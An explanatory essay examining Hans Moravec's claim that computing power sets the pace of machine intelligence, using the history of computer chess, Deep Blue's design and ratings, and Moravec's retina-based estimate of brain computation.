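# Hans Moravec on Computer Chess and Deep Blue as Evidence That Computing Power Drives Machine Intelligence

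## Moravec's thesis and how a chess program works

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that artificial intelligence advances at about the same rate as the computers its researchers use. In the late 1990s he used chess as evidence. Chess programs had played atrociously forty years earlier, but in May 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec attributed most of this improvement to faster hardware.

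Moravec came to this view by working on robots that could barely see. At Stanford in the 1970s he programmed the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot that sent television pictures to a large computer, which steered it. Moravec (1990) reported in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* that the Cart moved one metre every 10 to 15 minutes and needed about five hours for a 20-metre obstacle course. He received his doctorate for this work in 1980 and then, according to the *Hans Moravec biography* on his university page, moved to the Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

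### The compute thesis

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) began by noting that octopuses, birds and mammals evolved clever behaviour largely independently of one another, by trial and error. He reasoned that intelligence is therefore probably easier to build than his colleagues assumed, and that what they lacked was computing power.

Moravec estimated in two ways how far computers fell short of the brain's computing power. He first estimated that the human visual system carries out about 10,000 simple operations a second, each on a whole image of a million points. A PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He cut this figure to about 100,000, reasoning that a program can skip parts of the picture. He based his second estimate, a gap of about a million, on the number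 of neurons in the brain and how often they can fire.

The rest of the essay is about research strategy. Moravec argued that researchers without enough computing power have to look for efficient methods, even where nothing suggests that such methods exist. He compared this to designing the ideal aeroplane from first principles. With a strong enough engine, even a poor aeroplane gets off the ground, and its builders can then learn aerodynamics by flying it. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Fast computers would likewise let researchers try rival schemes and keep whatever worked.

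Moravec also expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power for human-level performance. His own later figures show that this was far too optimistic. In 1998 he judged that the largest supercomputers, which cost tens of millions of dollars each, were still up to a hundred times too weak. This error weakens his arithmetic more than his advice about strategy, but that advice rested mostly on analogy, since he had no record of machines getting better as their hardware got faster. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) cited one suggestive chess result. A program from Northwestern University had won the 1977 Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those chess programmers had used before.

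Twenty years later, Moravec published a series of chess results as a chart of ratings. The abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) states the compute thesis that AI systems generally get better "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware". Computers grew about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI did not improve to match. Moravec argued that this was because AI researchers never got the benefit. Their budgets shrank while their numbers grew, and a typical AI program in 1990 still ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), much as in 1960. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess programmers for the publicity.

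Chess therefore provides a test of Moravec's thesis. If computing power sets the pace of progress, chess programs should have pulled ahead of the rest of AI during those decades, and they did. But Moravec noted that the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, whose ideas may account for part of the lead.

Moravec's thesis can be read in three ways. The weakest version is that no program can reach human performance without enough computing power, however clever its design. A stronger version is that computing power determines how fast programs improve, because although ideas are also needed, researchers find them readily enough once machines can run them. The strongest version is that enough computing power will produce intelligence without any special insight.

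Moravec's essay is more careful than its slogan about flying, which sounds like the strongest version. In the closing section, titled "Bombast", he described the problems of AI as matters of scale and complexity that would yield to incremental improvements and "occasional insights into sub-problems". In the caption to his 1998 chess chart, he similarly attributed the rise to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring of positions, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, described the growth of computing power as setting the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines, which is again the middle claim.

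Moravec stated his thesis most clearly in reply to the economist Robin Hanson (1998), who asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* whether it implied that AI should dismiss most of its researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS and each of a thousand researchers starts with a 100-MIPS computer whose power doubles every year at the same cost. The researchers would have enough power in year 20. If seven-eighths of them were dismissed and the money went into hardware, the rest would have it in year 17. If only ten people were kept, they would have it in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, because many advances depend on luck and a small group gets few tries. He wrote that other bottlenecks would appear in such extreme cases,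 but that under the conditions of the time computer power was "the pacing factor".

Moravec's claim that computing power determines how fast machine intelligence advances was therefore conditional. Others in the debate accepted less of it. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational-intelligence researcher who took part in the same exchange as Hanson, called speed "just one necessary condition" alongside the right structure. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, doubted that it was even necessary.

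Moravec's claim about the pace of progress concerns which ingredient is scarce at a given time, so it could be true of 1998 but false of some later year. It can be tested fairly directly, because programs sometimes improve while the hardware stays the same. The more of the improvement that comes from better algorithms, the less computing power can explain. Chess suits this test well because the programs and their results are unusually easy to measure.

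### How a chess program searches

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It generates every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each move, and so on, forming a branching tree of positions. Each move by one player is called a ply. A position has about 35 legal moves on average (Marsland, 1991, *Computer Chess and Search*), so no program can follow the tree from an ordinary position to the end of the game. It has to stop at some depth and estimate how good the positions there are.

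The estimate comes from the evaluation function, the part of the program that scores a position without searching further. Material counts most. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, values a knight or bishop at 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook at around 5 and a queen at 8.5 to 10. The function then adjusts the total for factors such as king safety, piece mobility and pawn structure. It contains much of a program's chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built Deep Blue, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that the 1997 version's evaluation function recognised over 8,000 features of a position.

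The program uses a rule called minimax to choose a move from the scores at the bottom of the tree. Working upward, it gives each position the highest score among the available moves if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. The score at the top estimates the best outcome the program can force, within the limits of its search depth and evaluation function.

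Plain minimax is far too slow for deep searches. With 35 moves in every position, a 12-ply search ends in 35^12 positions, or about 3.4 × 10^18. A machine searching 200 million positions a second, roughly the speed Moravec credited to Deep Blue, would need more than 500 years to choose one move.

Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of 3. It then considers move B, and the first reply it examines limits B to a score of at most 2. B is already worse than A, even if the opponent has better replies, so the program can reject B without examining the other 34. The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree, for both players.

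The saving is greatest if the program looks at the best move first in every position. It then needs to prove only that its own best play secures at least a certain score against every possible reply, and that the opponent's best play holds it to that score whatever the program plays. In each proof, one side has a single move to consider at its turns and the other has all 35, so only six of the 12 levels branch. Each proof takes in 35^6 final positions, about 1.8 billion, which the machine could examine in nine seconds. The two proofs share one line of play, so the full minimum is 2 × 35^6 − 1, or about 3.7 billion positions and 18 seconds. Many accounts quote just 35^6, which is close enough for most purposes. For W moves per position and a depth of D ply, the minimum is W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. Marsland gives this general formula, which Donald Knuth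 and Ronald Moore proved in 1975.

Searching two ply deeper multiplies the minimum by 35, so each extra ply takes about six times as much computation on average (six is roughly the square root of 35). A computer ten times as fast therefore searches only about 1.3 ply deeper. This is important to Moravec's argument because speed has to grow exponentially for depth to increase at a steady rate.

Pruning also shows why it is hard to divide the credit between ideas and hardware. At 12 ply, perfect pruning cuts the work by a factor of about 900 million, far more than the ten-million-fold growth in Moravec's caption. But researchers had the basic idea by 1958, near the start of the period he charted, so it can't by itself explain much of the later improvement. Its value also depends on the hardware. At 4 ply it cuts the work by a factor of only about 600, and a slow machine can't search deep enough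 to get the larger savings.

Real programs can't know the best move before searching, so they guess. Deep Blue's chips looked at captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. Most programs search to one ply, then two, then three, using the results of each search to order the moves for the next. Regan notes that good ordering gets a program close to the ideal factor of six per ply.

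Programs also don't search every line to the same depth. If a search ends just after a queen has taken a pawn, the score includes the pawn but not the recapture of the queen. So programs continue through captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet. Deep Blue did much more of this, and its builders estimated that it typically gave up two ply of uniform depth to follow forcing lines. It still reached an average of 12.2 ply across all moves in a three-minute search. Campbell and colleagues measured an average speed of 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match. At that speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions, some six times the theoretical minimum for 12 ply, so the idealised example is not far off.

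In this style of play, which chess programmers call brute force, the program examines very many possibilities instead of selecting a few by judgement. The alternative, selective search, discards unpromising moves early, much as a human player does, but risks discarding the right one. In 1980 the brute-force machine Belle and the selective program Chaos tied for first place in the computer world championship, and Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence to date that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence for such a general lesson, but Deep Blue's predecessors followed it.

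### Ratings and the Kasparov matches

Chess measures playing strength on the Elo scale. A player's rating goes up after results better than the ratings predicted and down after worse ones. Only the difference between two players matters for the prediction. If one player leads another by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. These percentages are the same all the way up the scale, so a player rated 1200 should do as well against one rated 1000 as a 2800 does against a 2600. As rough landmarks, Regan gives 2200 for a master and 2500 for a grandmaster. Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800.

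Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, by 4 points to 2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

Deep Blue scored 58% in the rematch, which the formula predicts for a lead of about 60 rating points. Its 33% the year before corresponds to a deficit of 120. Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the two matches together had only twelve games, and the United States Chess Federation labels any rating based on 25 or fewer games provisional.

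## The rating chart and how much of the rise came from speed

### The chart and its slope

Moravec titled his chart of chess ratings "Agony to ecstasy". In his book *ROBOT* (1998), it runs from 800 in 1956, labelled "infant", to over 2700 in 1997, labelled "world champion". Regan describes the machines as lying close to a straight line up to Deep Thought II, a predecessor of Deep Blue. Moravec placed Deep Thought II near 2700 with a search depth of 11 ply. He gave Deep Blue 13 ply but a rating of only 2700 to 2750, well below the line.

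The lowest ratings are the least certain. The research group AI Impacts looked for Moravec's sources while preparing *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and found none. It read the first point as a rating of about 800 in 1957, probably for Alex Bernstein's program, the first complete chess program. The World Chess Federation did not adopt the Elo scale until 1971, so the figure is presumably someone's later estimate.

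The ten-million-fold increase in move sequences that Moravec credited in his caption is about 23 doublings, so a rise of 1,900 points is about 82 points per doubling, or 270 per tenfold increase. Other plausible endpoints change this slope only moderately. If the first programs should be rated 1200, the top of the range that AI Impacts found in common use for the 1950s and 1960s, the slope is 65 points per doubling. If instead Deep Blue should be rated 2860, which is 60 points above a Kasparov rated 2800, the slope is 89.

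All of these figures are calculated as if speed caused the entire rise, and the chart can't show whether it did. Hardware, search methods, opening books and tuning all improved over the same forty years. If better programs had contributed 900 of the 1,900 points, the chart would look the same, but each doubling of speed would have added only 43 points.

Part of the ten-million-fold increase came from a good design idea rather than better components. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built the chess machine Belle with circuits laid out like a chessboard, which could find every legal move in a position at once. Deep Thought and Deep Blue used chips wired in the same way, so they could examine far more positions than a general-purpose computer with similar components. Moravec's chart counts this gain as speed.

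### What extra search is worth

Researchers can isolate the effect of search depth by making a program play against a copy of itself that looks further ahead. Thompson pioneered this method with Belle. His first experiment, published in 1982, consisted of five 20-game matches at fixed depths from 3 to 8 ply, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. The extra ply was worth 246 rating points on average, and the gain did not shrink with depth. In a second experiment, published with Joe Condon in 1983, every version from 4 to 9 ply played every other, for 300 games in all. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with hints that it was shrinking from about 6 ply onwards.

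Each extra ply takes about six times as much computation, or 2.6 doublings, so Thompson's averages come to 95 and 84 points per doubling. The computer scientist Monroe Newborn compared how many positions different programs searched in three minutes with their tournament results, and suggested a similar figure of 100 points for each doubling of a brute-force program's speed.

These figures are all higher than the 82 points on Moravec's chart, which already attributes the whole rise to speed. If they were right, better programs would have contributed nothing, which is hard to believe. Newborn's comparison has the same weakness as the chart, because the fastest programs may also have been the best written. Thompson avoided that problem, but matches between copies of a program may exaggerate the value of depth. The deeper copy searches everything its opponent does plus one more ply, an advantage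 that may count for less against a player with different strengths.

Thompson also played too few games to measure the gain precisely. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed the published experiments of this kind and concluded that none gave statistically reliable differences in strength. By his formula, if the deeper version scores 15½ out of 20, the 95% range for its true advantage is about 65 to 540 rating points.

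Heinz estimated that a reliable test needed at least 1,000 games per match. He ran such a test with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, which played 14,650 games against copies of itself that searched one ply less.

| Depths (ply) | Deeper version won | Drew | Lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
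| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply roughly halved over this range. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gains at 9 to 12 ply were smaller than those at 6 to 8. Converting these gains into points per doubling is risky, though, because Fritz skipped many unpromising moves, so an extra ply may have taken much less than six times the computation.

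The deeper version drew games that it would have won at shallower depths, but it didn't lose more often. Draws limit how far ratings can rise, as Regan explained in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014). If a human rated 2800 can draw just one game in 50 against a program, the rating formula caps that program at 3600, however well it plays. Some of the diminishing returns therefore come from chess itself, and in a game with fewer draws, extra speed might keep improving results for longer.

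Regan also reported that chess programmers had once valued a doubling of speed at about 50 points, but by 2014 put it closer to 30. The neural-network program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows the same decline. It is rated 1,658 when it plays its network's first choice without searching, and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, about half the average gain for a tenfold increase on Moravec's chart.

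Deep Blue had already reached the range where more speed brings smaller gains. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its chip designer, wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that one of his original goals for Deep Thought was to see what happened when a Belle-class machine ran about a thousand times faster. A 1990 account of Deep Thought, reproduced on a page headed *Gary K.Kasparov*, gives the machine a performance rating above 2600 at 750,000 positions a second. The 1997 Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, 168 times as many, or 7.4 doublings. If its true strength was 2860, each doubling brought about 35 points. With Moravec's rating of 2700 to 2750, each brought at most 20. Even these gains weren't all due to speed, since Hsu's team heavily revised the chip before the rematch. Both ratings rest on small numbers of games, but only a very large error would bring the gain back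 up to 82 points per doubling.

In 1990, researchers disagreed about how far deeper search alone would take chess machines. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built the rival machine Hitech, predicted that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 ply, and some lines of play beyond 30. According to Regan, Deep Blue fell between the two projections. On Moravec's chart, the nearly straight line up to Deep Thought II appears to support Hsu's forecast, but Deep Blue's position counts against it.

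These numbers give a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from speed. A ten-million-fold increase that ended at 200 million positions a second started at about 20. Going from there to Deep Thought's 750,000 took about 15 doublings, which add nearly 1,280 points at Belle's lower figure of 84 points per doubling. The remaining eight doublings, at 35 points each, add 280. On these assumptions, speed accounts for about three quarters of a rise from 800 to 2860. The true share could well be lower, because the Belle figure may be inflated and the 35 points include improvements to the program. Even so, the estimate supports Moravec's judgement that speed mattered most among several causes.

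### Better programs on the same hardware

The opposite test is to limit the hardware and improve the program. Much of the improvement since Deep Blue has come from searching more selectively. With late move reductions, a program searches the moves that looked best in the previous round of searching to full depth and the others less deeply. With null moves, it lets the opponent move twice in a row, and if the opponent is still in trouble, the program can usually abandon the line without examining it closely.

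Regan reports that each extra ply multiplies the work of a search by about six, and that late move reductions can lower this factor to less than two. The reductions sometimes make the program miss a good move, so a 20-ply search that uses them is not equivalent to a full 20-ply search. But they also make faster hardware more useful. At a factor of two per ply, a computer ten times as fast searches 3.3 ply deeper, compared with 1.3 at a factor of six. As with alpha-beta pruning, this makes it hard to separate the contributions of hardware and ideas.

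Deep Junior, an Israeli program, gave an early sign of how much programs had improved when it drew a six-game match with Kasparov in 2003. It ran on a computer with a peak speed of about 15,000 MIPS, roughly a hundredth of a cautious estimate of Deep Blue's power and a two-hundredth of Moravec's own estimate. Regan also rated the two machines by the quality of their moves, which he measured with a later program. He put Deep Blue at 2850 in the 1997 match and Deep Junior at 2855 in 2003. The margins of error are about 200 and 275 points, so this is only weak evidence that the two were equally strong. If they were, better programs had made up for a hundredfold loss of computing power in six years.

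A 2014 test supports the same conclusion. A then-current program running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware fifty times as fast. At 50 rating points per doubling of speed, the newer program had to make up about 280 points to break even.

*Measuring hardware overhang*, published online in 2020, extended the comparison back to the early 1990s. Its author took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and imitated slower computers by limiting the number of positions it could search in a game. The slowed versions played 10,000 simulated matches against one another and against older programs used to calibrate the ratings. The author then used old benchmarks to work out what hardware could search that many positions under tournament conditions. Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with a 100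 MHz Intel 486 processor delivered about 70 MIPS in 1994.

This result is a projection, since Stockfish did not play Kasparov or any other human and did not run on a 486. The author kept memory constant, although a real 1994 desktop had much less of it, and acknowledged that this might be unrealistic. Ratings calibrated against other programs may also differ from ratings earned against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that a Google DeepMind chess network was rated 2895 against humans on Lichess, which has its own rating pool, but 2299 in a tournament of programs.

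The author credits algorithms with a 100- to 1,000-fold gain, measured against the best desktop programs of each period rather than against Deep Blue. Deep Blue had a much larger hardware advantage. By Moravec's estimate it ran at 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times the power of the 486. AI Impacts dates the first program rated above the best human to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. With Stockfish 8, desktops would have reached that level about twelve years earlier. The author's factor is the growth in desktop computing power over roughly that interval.

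Deep Blue's much larger margin has other causes. The 3 million MIPS figure is what a universal computer would need to match Deep Blue's special chips, and a well-written program for a universal computer would have searched differently. Chess programs also use processors less efficiently when they divide a search among many of them. Most importantly, extra speed added little strength at Deep Blue's level. At 35 points per doubling, a machine a tenth as fast would have been only about 115 points weaker. The factor of 100 to 1,000 is therefore the better measure of algorithmic progress.

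### Computation spent before the game

A defender of Moravec can reply that a modern program contains the results of much earlier computation. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in evaluation functions by massive empirical testing. In 2008 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman helped make Rybka much stronger by tuning it this way. A 486 might have been able to run Stockfish 8 in 1994, but nobody at the time had the computers to tune it.

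The reply is stronger for programs that learn how to evaluate positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. It then beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions a second, because it used a neural network to choose which ones to examine. Stockfish later added a small neural network that is fast enough to use inside an alpha-beta search. *PAWN* (2026) gives the first version of Stockfish an estimated rating of 2747 and version 18 a rating of 3692.

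Some networks now play well with almost no search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at DeepMind tested the networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In a tournament of programs, the networks were rated 2292 and 2418 without search, while Leela was rated 2858 with 400 simulations per move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a later Leela network, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Five wins against a player at that level are too little evidence to establish grandmaster strength, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* deliberately describes such networks as master-level.

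These networks still depend on search, but most of it happens during training. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, every network in this recent line of work learned by imitating a slower, stronger teacher. DeepMind's learned from positions that Stockfish had analysed. *Chessformer* (2026) describes another that learned from Leela, and reports that using this network made Leela strong enough to finish ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments. The top programs still search during the game too.

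Training can also replace much of the computation done during a game. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that a network called ChessLFM gains about 310 points when it searches, but takes 30 times as long over each move. Two of the networks introduced in *CHSM8*, both trained on recorded games, were 50 to 70 points stronger without search than ChessLFM was with it.

The compute thesis depends partly on how training is counted. A test on fixed playing hardware attributes all of the improvement to the newer program, even if most of its advantage came from computation during development. Moravec's claim was about the computing power available to researchers, so gains from training should count as gains from computing power. His 1998 paper proposed this arrangement for robots, with large computers at the factory processing the training data and distilling the results into efficient programs for the robots'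 more modest processors.

But training can't account for all of the algorithmic progress. Late move reductions and null moves are rules for saving effort, and a programmer could have written them for a much older computer. None of the comparisons above separates the two contributions, because that would require developing a modern program with only the computing power available in 1997, for tuning as well as for play.

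The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton drew a lesson from chess similar to Moravec's. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue's victory through massive search was one of his main examples. He recalled that it dismayed researchers who had tried to make programs understand chess as people do.

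*Measuring hardware overhang* summarises Sutton as saying that clever algorithms contribute a factor of two or less, while computation contributes orders of magnitude. If that is his claim, the study's results contradict it, because they show better programs contributing a factor of at least 100. Sutton's broader argument about which methods last has more support, because learned evaluation has replaced much of the handwritten chess knowledge in the best programs. Deep Blue only partly supports him, since its builders combined fast search with thousands of evaluation features and advice from grandmasters.

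## Deep Blue as a check on Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of how much computing power a human-level machine would need. In the 1998 paper, Moravec argued in five steps:

1. A computer would need 1,000 MIPS to do the work of the retina. The brain is 100,000 times larger, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS.
2. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second. Ordinary chess programs use about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS.
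3. That is about 1/30 of the estimate for the brain.
4. Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.
5. Deep Blue and Kasparov played at nearly the same level, so the match supports the estimate.

Moravec bases his estimate of 100 million MIPS entirely on the retina. In an online excerpt from his book, he derives the figure without mentioning chess. He uses Deep Blue afterwards as independent support.

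### From the retina to the brain

Moravec started from the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina makes these million detections about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

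Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by volume. He gave the brain 1,500 cubic centimetres and described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A square centimetre of tissue that thick has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. His factor of 100,000 therefore requires a retina about a third that size. The real retina is larger than a square centimetre, so correcting its size would lower his estimate for the brain.

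The decision to scale by volume rather than by neuron count made a bigger difference. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimate in the 1970s was 1 million MIPS. In the mid-1980s he scaled up the retina by its number of neurons and got 10 million. For the 1998 book he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 million. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is about a third of the 1980s estimate and three times the 1970s one.

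Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper in the same exchange as Hanson, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. The retina is a thin, repetitive and highly optimised sheet of cells, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He also thought neurons were a better basis for scaling than volume. He calculated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. This was a slip, because a smaller multiplier than Moravec's gives a smaller estimate, of 1 to 10 million MIPS.

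Sandberg's other calculation gave a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to process, the brain needs 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a convincing computer equivalent. But he defended using volume as the basis for his estimate. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, however many neurons that took. The retina might compute more per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, because vision is so important, or less, because it has to be transparent, so his figure could be too high or too low. He rejected Sandberg's method of counting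 signals because the number needed for a given result depends heavily on how the tissue is organised.

Later estimates differ widely. In a 2020 report on brain computation for the funder Coefficient Giving, Joe Carlsmith gave less weight to figures scaled up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Modelling the brain's mechanisms gave him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations a second, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses his preferred figure of 10^15. If one such operation counts as roughly one instruction, Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 10^14 operations a second, well inside that range. Simulating the brain's physical workings would take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes figures by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 for a simulation that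 includes the brain's metabolism. Because the estimates differ so much, an independent check would be valuable.

### How Deep Blue worked

Moravec wrote that Deep Blue had 256 chess chips and a host computer with 32 processors. According to Campbell and colleagues, who built it, the 1997 machine had 480 chips and 30 processors. This error doesn't affect his argument, which uses only the speed of the whole machine. He also put the average search depth at 14 ply, nearly two more than the builders reported.

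The host was an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer made of workstation processors joined by a fast switch, and each processor controlled 16 chips. In the 12-ply search that Hsu (1999) describes, one processor searched the first four ply, which led to about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched the next four ply, which multiplied the number of positions by another thousand. The chips searched the last four, along with any captures that followed. The host's software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so it could follow forcing lines selectively, some to about 40 ply, without slowing the machine.

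Each chip was a complete chess machine, with circuits for generating moves, scoring positions and controlling the search. To score a position, it first ran a fast evaluation, which took one clock cycle and covered the terms that mattered most and were easy to compute, such as the value and placement of the pieces. If this left the score in doubt, a slow evaluation took another 11 cycles to scan the board column by column for features such as pins, trapped pieces and weaknesses around the king. A chip needed about ten cycles per position on average and searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

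Speed was Hsu's secondary goal in designing these chips. In 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but Kasparov then found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed had not been enough, and put as much chess knowledge on the new chip as he could. The team could adjust the weight of each feature through software, and did so between games in 1997. More programming work could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge instead.

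Campbell and colleagues attributed the win to several factors. They considered Deep Blue's large search capacity, its deeper search of forcing lines and its complex evaluation function all critical. They also credited the tuning of that function, the endgame databases and an "extended book", which nudged the machine towards opening moves that grandmasters had favoured in a database of 700,000 games.

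The chip's first tests suggest how much its evaluation function contributed. A hardware fault slowed the chip to 7–14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial PC program, but it still won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998) reports that Hsu called the evaluation function the key to success. Hsu also warned against inferring true playing strength from such results, because his machines were exploiting serious weaknesses in the commercial programs. Still, if two machines search equally fast and one wins every game, search speed alone is a poor measure of what they are doing.

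### Converting chess positions into MIPS

Part of this difference should show up in MIPS, since a richer evaluation takes more instructions. Moravec's figure of 16,000 instructions per position is an average for chess programs on ordinary computers, and Deep Blue's chips may have done more work than that. In a 1998 talk, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu rated each chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions a second, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. Fotland's report of the talk gives only the lower figure. An average of 40,000 is probably too high, because the chips skipped the slow evaluation for about 85% of positions at realistic search depths.

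The search speed is also uncertain. Hsu gave 200 million positions a second as the sustained speed, but the average in the 1997 match was 126 million. If every chip had run constantly at full speed, the total would have been about a billion. The table shows Deep Blue's power in millions of MIPS for each combination, with the fraction of Moravec's brain estimate in brackets.

| Positions a second | 10,000 instructions each | 16,000 instructions each | 40,000 instructions each |
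|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million (match average) | 1.3 (1/79) | 2.0 (1/50) | 5.0 (1/20) |
| 200 million (sustained) | 2.0 (1/50) | 3.2 (1/31) | 8.0 (1/12) |
| 1 billion (theoretical peak) | 10 (1/10) | 16 (1/6) | 40 (1/2.5) |

The peak figures can be set aside, because the chips never played at that speed. The others range from 1.3 to 8 million MIPS, so Moravec's 3 million is a reasonable middle value. If anything, it may be too high, because Campbell and colleagues estimated the machine's parallel efficiency at 8% to 12%, so its 480 chips achieved about as much as 40 to 60 would have at full efficiency. A single processor searching roughly 80 to 140 million positions a second could have done the same job.

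Sandberg objected more basically to the unit itself, because MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the processor's design, and so may mean little when the systems are very different. Moravec replied that he used several suites of benchmarks, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. This is a good answer for ordinary computers, but Deep Blue's chess chips couldn't run those benchmarks. Each chip spent about ten clock cycles on a position that would take an ordinary processor at least 10,000 instructions, so Deep Blue's rating depends almost entirely on how positions are converted into instructions.

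Moravec said that the 3 million MIPS applied only to chess. In the caption to another of his charts, in *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers*, Moravec (1998) put Deep Blue's general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS, which he estimated was enough to match one retina. On his terms, the chess figure is still the right one to compare with a brain, because he rated both machines and animals by the smallest universal computer that could mimic their behaviour. Most animals, like chess chips, can't be reprogrammed. A universal computer can, but he thought that it might need ten or more times the resources of a specialised machine for the same task.

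Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange with Hanson and Sandberg, proposed getting both speed and flexibility from programmable logic chips, whose circuits software can rearrange. He guessed that a $20 chip could hold one of Deep Blue's evaluators, so 256 of them would add less than $6,000 to the cost of a powerful desktop computer. Programmers could set up the same chips for tasks other than chess. Clemmensen wrote that if he was right, the hardware for human-level AI already existed. But by Moravec's figures, such a machine would have had only 1/30 of the brain's power, and only for tasks that suited its circuits.

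Moravec accepted that special hardware is sometimes worth using, but thought the advantage might not last. Motorola was giving up hardware modems because ordinary processors had become fast enough to do the job in software. Clemmensen answered that hardware designers then move on to harder tasks. Moravec was cautious partly because of his experience in 1992, when he tried to run a robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, twice the power of the workstation on his desk, because the processors spent too long exchanging data.

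### Kasparov's efficiency

Moravec's argument would work equally well with any of the fractions in the table, because he had no separate estimate of how efficiently Kasparov used his brain. He divided Deep Blue's power by his estimate for the brain, got 1/30, and judged that plausible, but it is hard to see why he would have found 1/300 less plausible.

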